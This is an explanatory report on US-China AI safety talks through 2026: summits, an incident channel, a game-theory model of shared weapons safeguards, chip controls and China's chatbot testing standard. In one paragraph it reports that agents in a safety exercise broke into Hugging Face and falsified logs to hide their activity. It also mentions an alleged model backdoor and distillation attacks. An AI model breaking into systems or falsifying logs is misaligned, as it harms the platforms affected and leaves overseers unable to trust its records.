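# US-China cooperation on AI safety: controllable models and shared limits on help with making weapons

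## What the two governments have agreed so far

In 2026, the US and Chinese governments opened an official dialogue on AI risks and agreed to set up a line for reporting serious incidents. They have not published a shared rule, or a draft of one, that would require developers to keep their models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest AI models, and people everywhere use them. A model that would teach a stranger to make a CBRN weapon endangers both countries, whichever of them it came from. Most of what the two countries' leaders have said publicly is about keeping AI under human control, which is a separate issue from stopping models from giving weapons advice.

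### The terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. An example is the newest model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which can help with tasks as different as filling out a tax form and writing a computer program.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. A clinic might run one on its own computers so that patients' notes never leave the building. Once the clinic has downloaded the model, the developer cannot take it back or see how the clinic uses it.

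An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter. If asked to book a trip, it compares trains, fills in the forms and pays.

*Controllability* is the degree to which people can direct, limit, correct and stop a model or an agent built on it. If a traveller notices while an agent is booking a trip that the date is wrong and tells it to stop, a controllable agent stops before paying.

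*Moderation* means stopping a model from giving certain outputs. Developers do this by training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and answers, and restricting who may use it. An example is a homework chatbot declining to tell a pupil how to make explosives.

A model can have moderation without controllability. An agent that has refused every weapons request its testers could think of may still keep working on a company's servers after its operator tells it to stop, because training it to refuse some questions does not teach it to obey a stop command. During a safety exercise in the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA. A filter on weapons questions would not have caught the break-in or the falsified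 logs.

The reverse case is more directly relevant to a weapons rule. A model that does exactly what its operator orders, and stops as soon as it is told to, is fully controllable, but it is dangerous if the operator wants a nerve agent. Two governments could therefore sincerely agree that AI must stay under human control without settling what a model may tell the people who control it.

### From Geneva to Beijing

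American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

The first agreement came that November, when Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that decisions on the use of nuclear weapons must remain in human hands, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report by Centrum.cz on the later Shenzhen talks. The agreement was very narrow, covering one decision by the two countries' armed forces and placing no duty on any developer.

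Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced this on 19 May in reply to a question at his daily briefing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) includes no date or agenda for the talks. By July, officials were aiming to hold them in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Reuters' sources cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

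### September 2026: one agreement in two texts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, met in New York on 20 September. They discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). China's commerce ministry counts that round of consultations, which ran until 23 September, as the first session of the AI dialogue. The ministry says Bessent and He set up the dialogue within the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

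Trump and Xi spoke differently about controlling AI that week. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, hours before he received Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Later that day, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to ensure that AI develops "always under human control". Roytburg, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), saw the gap between Trump's posts and Bessent's proposal as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy were not fully in line. The only proposal that week that came close to a weapons rule was from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic.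 Roytburg reported that he asked the UN Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

The White House published the summit's results late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council followed a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' passages on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage and the White House's claim about terminology.

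| | White House fact sheet | Chinese State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "established" | agreement "on the establishment" |
| Purpose | to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | the same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | the same, with "AI" for "SI" |

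The two governments' texts are so similar that officials probably negotiated a single text. The visible difference is what they call the technology. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence, and the White House says the two leaders agreed to use it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* read as neither confirming nor denying Trump's account.

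The two versions have little in common beyond committing the governments to exchange views and open a channel, and neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

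Weapons came up only as a possible later subject. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent said future discussions could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In the same article, Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue and repeated Beijing's view that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Trump had denounced a similar arrangement in New York a week earlier.

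### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Xi hosted the third summit of the year in Shenzhen, alongside the meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A shared understanding of how to test a model would be a step towards a common rule, because without it neither government could tell whether a developer had followed the rule.

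The official record of the meeting is short and comes almost entirely from the Chinese side. According to the Chinese readout, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump their countries should jointly head off AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", words quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On 19 November the White House published *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), a recap of an interview that Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen, but it had released no readout of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared at the end of that week.

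#### "Minimum guardrails"

Everything else reported about Shenzhen comes from what American officials told journalists. The most widely repeated phrase is "minimum guardrails". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, attributes it to an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition". A Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, cites Reuters on the same interview and includes both remarks in translation.

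The phrase therefore traces back to Trump speaking to a broadcaster. Two secondhand accounts agree on the substance, so he very likely said something similar, but his exact English words are unconfirmed. There is no confirmation that both governments agreed to the phrase. The Chinese wording about security risks and human control is compatible with guardrails of some kind, but it does not commit China to writing any.

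On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump went a little further, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what these would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The remark still matters as a public position because in September Trump had wanted to leave things exactly as they were.

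On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful handling. He added that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). His opposition to "globalist regulation" is compatible with the joint guardrails if he means rules from the United Nations or another multilateral body, and if the guardrails are a deal between the two governments. The rest of his sentence is harder to reconcile with them, because a ban on certain outputs is a control on AI, and developers would dispute whether it also stifles AI. On the most generous reading, Trump has left room for a short bilateral rule that places little burden on American companies.

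#### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a separate understanding that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he also described it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both versions. Armies use AI to pick out objects in drone footage and to sort intelligence, so the first version would seem to cover many small decisions that the second does not.

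VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account includes the general line about human control but, according to Centrum.cz, mentions no specific limits on military systems. Any such limit would have to specify whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm every strike, a question Centrum.cz also raised. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

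For now, the claim rests on one government's oral account of a conversation. Beijing's published statements are consistent with that account but don't confirm it. If the account is right, the two governments have extended the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. The commitment would still bind only their armed forces, so, like the 2024 statement, it wouldn't cover a private person asking a chatbot about pathogens.

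Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shenzhen, and the three adopted a four-point "Peace Declaration". The Romanian report lists the declaration's subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil products and reform of the United Nations, and does not include AI among them.

### The dialogue, the channel and Miami

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Both September texts included a promise to hold one, and China's commerce ministry gave the end of November as the deadline. The Korea Times took the promise to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that meeting would advance the dialogue. The leaders did discuss AI there, but press accounts of the summit describe no separate session under Bessent and He, and by late November neither government appears to have announced one. By contrast, China's commerce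 ministry did publicize the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, held by video link on 13 November. Most likely, the leaders' conversation replaced the promised round, or the round was delayed.

Several experts who spoke to VOA in the autumn thought that even a first exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would count as success in November. Such an exchange may have happened in private, but there is no public sign of it, or of the exchange on testing methods that Bessent had expected.

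The incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November. Bessent and He had discussed it in September, but communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials (VOA 2026, relaying Reuters). Nothing in the accounts of the Shenzhen summit suggests that this changed. In an emergency, the two governments would presumably still depend on one senior official telephoning another.

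Trump and Xi are next due to meet in December at the Group of 20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort in Miami. They confirmed the meeting in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Neither side has published an AI agenda for it, and Trump gave no date for his joint guardrails. Time may be short. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that this had left Trump less room to deliver on his promises. She also thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made AI safety talks less likely. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress convenes in January.

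Two and a half years of meetings have produced no published joint standard on which answers a model must withhold or how a tester would recognise a failure. In September, Bessent named biological weapons capabilities as a topic for a future session. In mid-November, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other planned talks would deal with the potential misuse of AI, but neither statement came with a text.

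## Whether both sides gain from a common rule

Neither government is likely to accept a rule on weapons answers unless it expects to be better off with the rule than without it. The argument that both would gain rests on four claims:

- A terrorist or criminal group that made a CBRN weapon with a model's help would harm both countries.
- The model could come from either country.
- Neither country can protect itself by safeguarding only its own models.
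- Safeguards cost a country little in its competition with the other.

### How well the four claims hold up

Even McGuire, a prominent sceptic of the talks, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries if a non-state actor used AI to develop it. He led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, she proposes starting with cyberattacks and biology.

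A small poll gives some idea of how much progress the talks might make on that shared interest. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve topics for the dialogue by value and feasibility. The risk that models enable CBRN and explosives attacks ranked near the top on the two scores combined. However, the seven respondents who were former US officials and had taken part in talks with China gave only two topics better than even odds of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix security holes in open-source software. The other six, who work on AI safety or in unofficial expert dialogues, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. All thirteen were Kimmel's contacts or referrals, and none were Chinese officials, so the poll is weak evidence about what Beijing would accept.

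The claim that either country's models could be the source is also sound. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. But Chinese models lag behind American ones, by eight months according to an estimate McGuire gave before the Beijing summit in May. On that estimate, a dangerous new ability would usually appear first in an American model, and for about eight months American safeguards alone could keep it from strangers. The lag may be shorter now. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close it came to the American frontier, according to Xiao. Even if the lag is still eight months, the two governments have already spent longer than that without managing to write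 a rule.

Whether one country's safeguards are enough depends on how easily people can use the other country's models, and at present this is very easy. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that Airbnb uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, and that Chinese researchers reach American models through overseas proxies, although the American companies officially don't allow it. Someone looking for help with a weapon could likewise choose whichever country's model had weaker safeguards. Safeguards on the best model would still be worth having, because they would deny that person the best help even if a weaker model elsewhere had none. But a good enough model from a third country with lax safeguards would serve that person just as well, so a bilateral rule would protect people only as long as the United States and China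 stay ahead of everyone else.

The debate in Washington is mostly about how much safety rules would slow American developers. Trump cancelled the first version of an executive order on AI in May 2026, hours before he was due to sign it, because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. That version gave the government ninety days to test powerful new models before release, and the one he signed in June gave it thirty, on a voluntary basis. If only American developers waited, and the delay held up their next models as well as the release, thirty days would cut an eight-month lead by about an eighth. If Chinese developers waited too, the lead would not change, which is an argument for a common rule over a national one.

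Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, uses China's record to argue that testing rules need not stop a country's developers from competing. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register generative models and test them with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics before releasing them to the public. A model must answer at least 90 percent "correctly". Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. Even so, Chinese models were far behind American ones in 2023 and competitive with them by early 2025.

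Sheehan credits research talent, capital and computing power, which he thinks matter far more than policy. He does not say that regulation helped. China's record therefore shows that a country can impose heavy testing and still catch up, but nobody knows how much faster it would have moved without the testing. Weapons safeguards could also burden developers more or less than political ones. For example, a crude filter that turned away legitimate biologists would lose a developer some valuable customers.

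### A two-country model

A simple example with invented numbers shows why the size of the cost matters so much. Suppose two countries each choose between safeguarding their AI models and leaving them lax. Safeguards cost the country that adopts them an amount *c*. A lax model causes each country an expected loss of 5, whichever country built it.

The table gives the result for one country. The other country faces the same choices.

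| Assumption | Both safeguard | It alone safeguards | It alone is lax | Both lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses add up, *c* = 3 | −3 | −8 | −5 | −10 |
| Losses add up, *c* = 7 | −7 | −12 | −5 | −10 |
| Losses add up, *c* = 12 | −12 | −17 | −5 | −10 |
| One lax model is enough, *c* = 3 | −3 | −8 | −5 | −5 |

If the losses from two lax models add up, a country's own safeguards spare it a loss of 5 whatever the other country does. When the cost of safeguards, *c*, is below 5, each country will adopt them without an agreement. When *c* is between 5 and 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by staying lax whatever the other does, but both would do better if both adopted safeguards. If *c* is 7, for example, both end up at −10 when they could have had −7. A deal would help them both, but each would be tempted to break it. When *c* is above 10, a country's safeguards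 cost more than the harm they prevent in both countries combined, so the countries have no reason to agree on them.

Now suppose that attackers need only one lax model, so that a second one adds no further harm. With *c* = 3, the only change to the table is that each country's result when both are lax improves from −10 to −5. A country that safeguards alone gives up 3 and still suffers the full loss of 5. Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither country can gain by changing course alone. Either both safeguard, at −3 each, or both stay lax, at −5 each. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries prefer that both safeguard, but each will do so only if it believes that the other is doing the same.

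In the model, each government would have to be more than 60 percent confident that the other is safeguarding before safeguarding became its better choice. If *p* is the probability that the other country is safeguarding, then safeguarding costs 3 + 5(1 − *p*) on average and staying lax costs 5, so safeguarding is better when *p* is above 3/5. The threshold is *c*/5, so reducing *c* from 3 to 1 would lower it to 20 percent, and each side would need less evidence about the other before acting.

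CBRN weapons seem closer to the case in which one lax model is enough, because a determined person can try one model after another. Losses would add up more where people ask only the chatbot they already have. If the assurance game roughly describes the situation, the governments mainly lack evidence about each other.

The most important thing missing from the model is relative power. Each country in it cares only about its own losses, but in reality each also cares about getting ahead of the other. Suppose a country gains an advantage worth 3 by staying lax while its rival safeguards. Its result in the last row improves from −5 to −2, which is better than the −3 it gets from safeguarding. The assurance game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and evidence that the rival is safeguarding no longer helps, because a country that trusts this evidence does better by cheating. With these numbers,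 the change happens once the advantage is worth more than 2.

The country that is behind may also worry that an agreement will keep it behind. If it counts that as a loss of more than 2, it would rather both countries were lax than that both safeguard, and no amount of verification will get it to sign.

The model also treats each country as a single actor, although companies would pay for most of the safeguards and the public would suffer most of the harm. It assumes that safeguards always work and that the countries choose only once. In practice, each country could respond to the other's cheating, which makes cooperation easier to sustain even in a prisoner's dilemma.

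### The case against talks

McGuire's objection is essentially that Beijing cares about relative power above all else. He thinks it worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with AI, and sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where American technical experts described shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* supports that account, noting that the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led the delegation, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance.

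He adds that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and would see any limit on its AI as arms control. He points out that Washington and Moscow reached no substantive agreement on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban within nine months. Chinese leaders have not had a comparable scare.

McGuire sees three ways forward. Washington could loosen chip controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster to change minds in Beijing, or tighten the controls until the American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He favors the last, which he calls "maximum pressure". He argues that if China were far behind and frightened of American AI, it would accept limits on both countries and keep to them for fear of getting caught.

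The history of nuclear weapons can also support the opposite conclusion. China Books Review's *Before parity* holds that credible talks on control will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities, as the Soviet Union eventually did. Kimmel similarly says that China now appears to be racing for nuclear parity because it does not want to negotiate from behind. If AI follows that pattern, a wider gap would delay a deal. Nobody can settle this by analogy, and McGuire's strategy would take years to test.

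McGuire is persuasive about agreements that would slow China's development of AI, such as broad limits on capability, but much less so about a narrow rule on outputs. A rule against helping strangers make nerve agents would slow that development very little, since a developer could build the most capable model in the world and still comply. Beijing's interest in the worst risks also now looks like more than cover for complaints about chips. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

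Other critics cite China's record of keeping agreements. In 2015, the two governments agreed not to support cyber theft of trade secrets intended to give their companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A rule limiting the help AI models give with making weapons would avoid this problem, because testers can read a model's answers without knowing its developers' intent.

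Kimmel thinks China may see ambitious deals as a covert way to contain its rise, and reports that Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Almost all of China's models are open-weight, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn that Beijing would see a demand to restrict them as a backdoor attempt to hold back its AI industry. A rule could address part of this concern by leaving model size and computing power alone, but not all of it, because any serious limit on weapons help has to deal with open-weight models.

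#### Copying and backdoors

The two countries also accuse each other of stealing from AI models and spying through them. The American accusation concerns *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have come close to American models partly through "large-scale distillation attacks". After the release of Kimi K3, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. On the Chinese side, Xiao reports that the national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

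These quarrels would make a common rule harder to run even if every accusation were false. A developer that fears copying will not want foreign testers to ask its newest model thousands of questions, and a government that fears backdoors will not install the other side's testing software. Singer proposes limiting what the two sides exchange. They could discuss how to organize a *red team*, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problem. They would not share specialist biological knowledge or explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. He would also have the US government work closely with developers, who know best which details would reveal a trade secret. This approach seems sufficient for exchanging methods, but a binding rule would probably require more access than Singer would allow.

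#### Safety as a trade barrier

A ban on a rival's models can protect domestic companies as well as national security. MacCarthy thinks Washington might want to shut out Chinese models to protect American AI companies, much as it protects American carmakers with prohibitive tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles. He proposes common safety tests instead. A neutral technical body would set the standards, and authorized auditors would apply them to every model.

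His enforcement plan partly weakens this alternative. He suggests requiring companies that host open-weight models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to check that foreign models have passed "specific US safety certifications". Chinese developers could reasonably call that a trade barrier, even if the test were fair. A more credible arrangement would let a laboratory in either country issue the certificate and require the other country to recognize it.

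### What each side could gain

MacCarthy would make market access the reward for passing the tests. Both governments are moving towards banning each other's models, and he thinks the bans would be expensive. He cites an estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A certificate could keep that market open to Chinese developers and let American companies continue using cheap models.

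American developers would gain less from this. China has not approved any American model for use there, and a certificate that a model limits help with making weapons would not change that, because the model would still have to pass China's tests of political content. Market access gives Chinese companies and American users a good reason to want a standard, but it gives OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to want one.

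Another possible incentive is access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. *Before parity* suggests that Washington offer a negotiated list of Chinese firms tightly controlled use of the model in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's own engineers would run the tests on the firms' code. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep this off the agenda, and quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who says the idea is now "politically radioactive" in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive has already refused one Chinese think tank's request for access.

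Exchanging safety methods requires less of each government and is more likely. MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings at which experts compare how they test models and reduce risks, with no concessions on either side. They take the term "parallel" action from Sheehan, meaning that each government adopts a safeguard because it thinks the safeguard is worthwhile, without waiting for the other. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example, since each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge.

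In the two-country model, parallel action is enough when losses add up and *c* is below 5, but not in the assurance game, where a country that acts alone pays for safeguards and remains exposed. The meetings would still help in that game, because shared methods could lower *c* and each side would learn something about how seriously the other takes its testing.

Developers also have reason to fear how governments would respond to an attack. In June 2026 they saw a mild version of that response, although no disaster had prompted it. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology. Three days later, MacCarthy and Schonander recount, the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. Washington has since lifted the controls on Fable 5. If someone did kill thousands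 of people with a model's help, the US and Chinese governments would probably go much further, and a developer with a record of passing an agreed test could argue more strongly for staying in business. This is a strong incentive in principle, but companies and governments often put off paying to prevent a disaster until one has happened.

### The dispute over chips

China wants advanced American chips and the United States wants safer Chinese models, but most specialists who favor talks advise against trading one for the other. MacCarthy and Schonander say Washington should not even consider giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-weight models. They also say that holding back Chinese models is the job of export controls, not safety talks. Singer would reject any "chips for safety" deal, and Kimmel would leave chips to the economic talks.

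McGuire agrees that chips should stay off the agenda, but he wants tighter controls alongside the talks. Anthropic likewise argues that the two countries are most likely to cooperate on safety if the United States defends its lead in computing power. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from tighter controls.

Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* presents the other side of the dispute. Triolo thinks a strategy of publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby goes further and would consider loosening the export controls in exchange for a safety pact, since the controls did not prevent China from building powerful AI.

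It is unclear how much such a concession would achieve. Stan (2026), in *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year*, reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September. Beijing's interest in American chips evidently depends on the chip and the terms.

#### The November rule

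On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. Chip suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients. It took effect on the day of the summit, and existing operations have 90 days to get any authorization they need, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

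China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In September, Xiao had advised against imposing new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The Commerce Department did almost exactly that, although its reason may have had little to do with the talks. Rush Doshi, a China director on Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang.

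The rule also shows how hard it is to keep the two subjects apart. The Treasury and the National Security Council developed it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI dialogue, so his Chinese counterparts are unlikely to separate his role in the talks from his department's role in the rule.

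Even so, the quarrel did not stop the leaders from discussing AI. The Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on it, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and CNA noted that the readout left out chips. The discussion is mild evidence against the view that tighter controls make talks impossible, but it doesn't support McGuire's view that they make China more willing to accept limits, because the leaders announced none. Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. As long as he suggests such sales are possible, Beijing has a reason to keep bringing up chips, even when they are not on the agenda.

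## What each country already requires of its developers

China requires chatbots to be tested before release. The United States has no such federal requirement, although California and New York require the largest developers to publish plans for preventing disasters. A common rule could borrow from both systems, but neither has a rule that would be enough by itself. China's numerical tests for refusals mostly cover political subjects, while the two state laws cover CBRN weapons but don't require models to pass a test.

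### How China tests chatbots

China's basic regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. It covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion, the company must file it with the regulator and submit a safety assessment. The regulation is fairly general, and supporting standards give the practical requirements, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains.

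TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, first published the tests in final form in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then included the same tests in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard known as GB/T 45654 that took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the national standard, so some of the companies that a common rule would have to cover already have experience writing numerical tests.

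| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Passing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% |
| Refusals of prohibited questions | 500 | 300 | at least 95% |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 500 | 300 | at most 5% |

The 31 risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discriminating against people from a particular region, disclosing trade secrets and defaming someone. Developers must update the question banks at least once a month.

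The limit on refusing harmless questions stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. A weapons rule would need a similar limit, because the easiest way to stop a model from helping with a nerve agent is to stop it from discussing chemistry.

A developer can run the tests itself or hire an outside assessor. Under the 2024 document, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report. A company that meets only some of the requirements may report partial compliance, but must explain why it falls short and how it plans to meet the rest.

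The refusal limits have less legal force than their precision suggests, because GB/T marks a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. The 2025 version also moved the 95 and 5 percent limits from the main requirements to an appendix headed "for reference", although the 90 percent requirement stayed in the main text. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition between its developers. But the standard supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting its chatbot approved.

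### Why a model could pass and still help with a weapon

GB/T 45654 does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bank of prohibited questions has to cover 17 of the 31 risks: nine forms of discrimination and eight violations of "socialist core values". Those eight include promoting terrorism, promoting violence, and a catch-all for other content that Chinese law prohibits. A developer could reasonably add weapons questions under one of these, but doesn't have to. A question about how to culture a pathogen also fits these categories poorly, because the person asking isn't promoting anything.

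Even if a developer included weapons questions, its model could answer all of them and still pass. Suppose that 20 of the 500 prohibited questions are about weapons, the minimum for any one listed risk. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. If the model answered those 12 and refused the other 288, it would refuse 96 percent of the sample and pass. A weapons rule would therefore need a separate score for weapons questions.

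The harmless questions also need not cover chemistry or biology, so a model that refused every biology question could still pass. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. This requirement is presumably meant to stop developers from avoiding political trouble by making their models refuse to discuss China at all.

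In one sentence of the 2024 document, TC260 required providers to pay attention to the risk that people would use generative AI to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons. The same sentence called for caution about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The document included no test for any of these risks. TC260 may have left the sentence out of the 2025 standard because it was preparing a longer treatment of such risks, which it released that September.

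### What Chinese officials have written about weapons

That longer treatment, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, lists losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the framework a standards roadmap, meaning it indicates which standards may come next.

According to the reasoning quoted in China Daily, developers train models on broad data that may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and some models can also look up documents while they answer. Without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could use such models to acquire know-how and even "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" the weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) regards the passage as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment of the problem.

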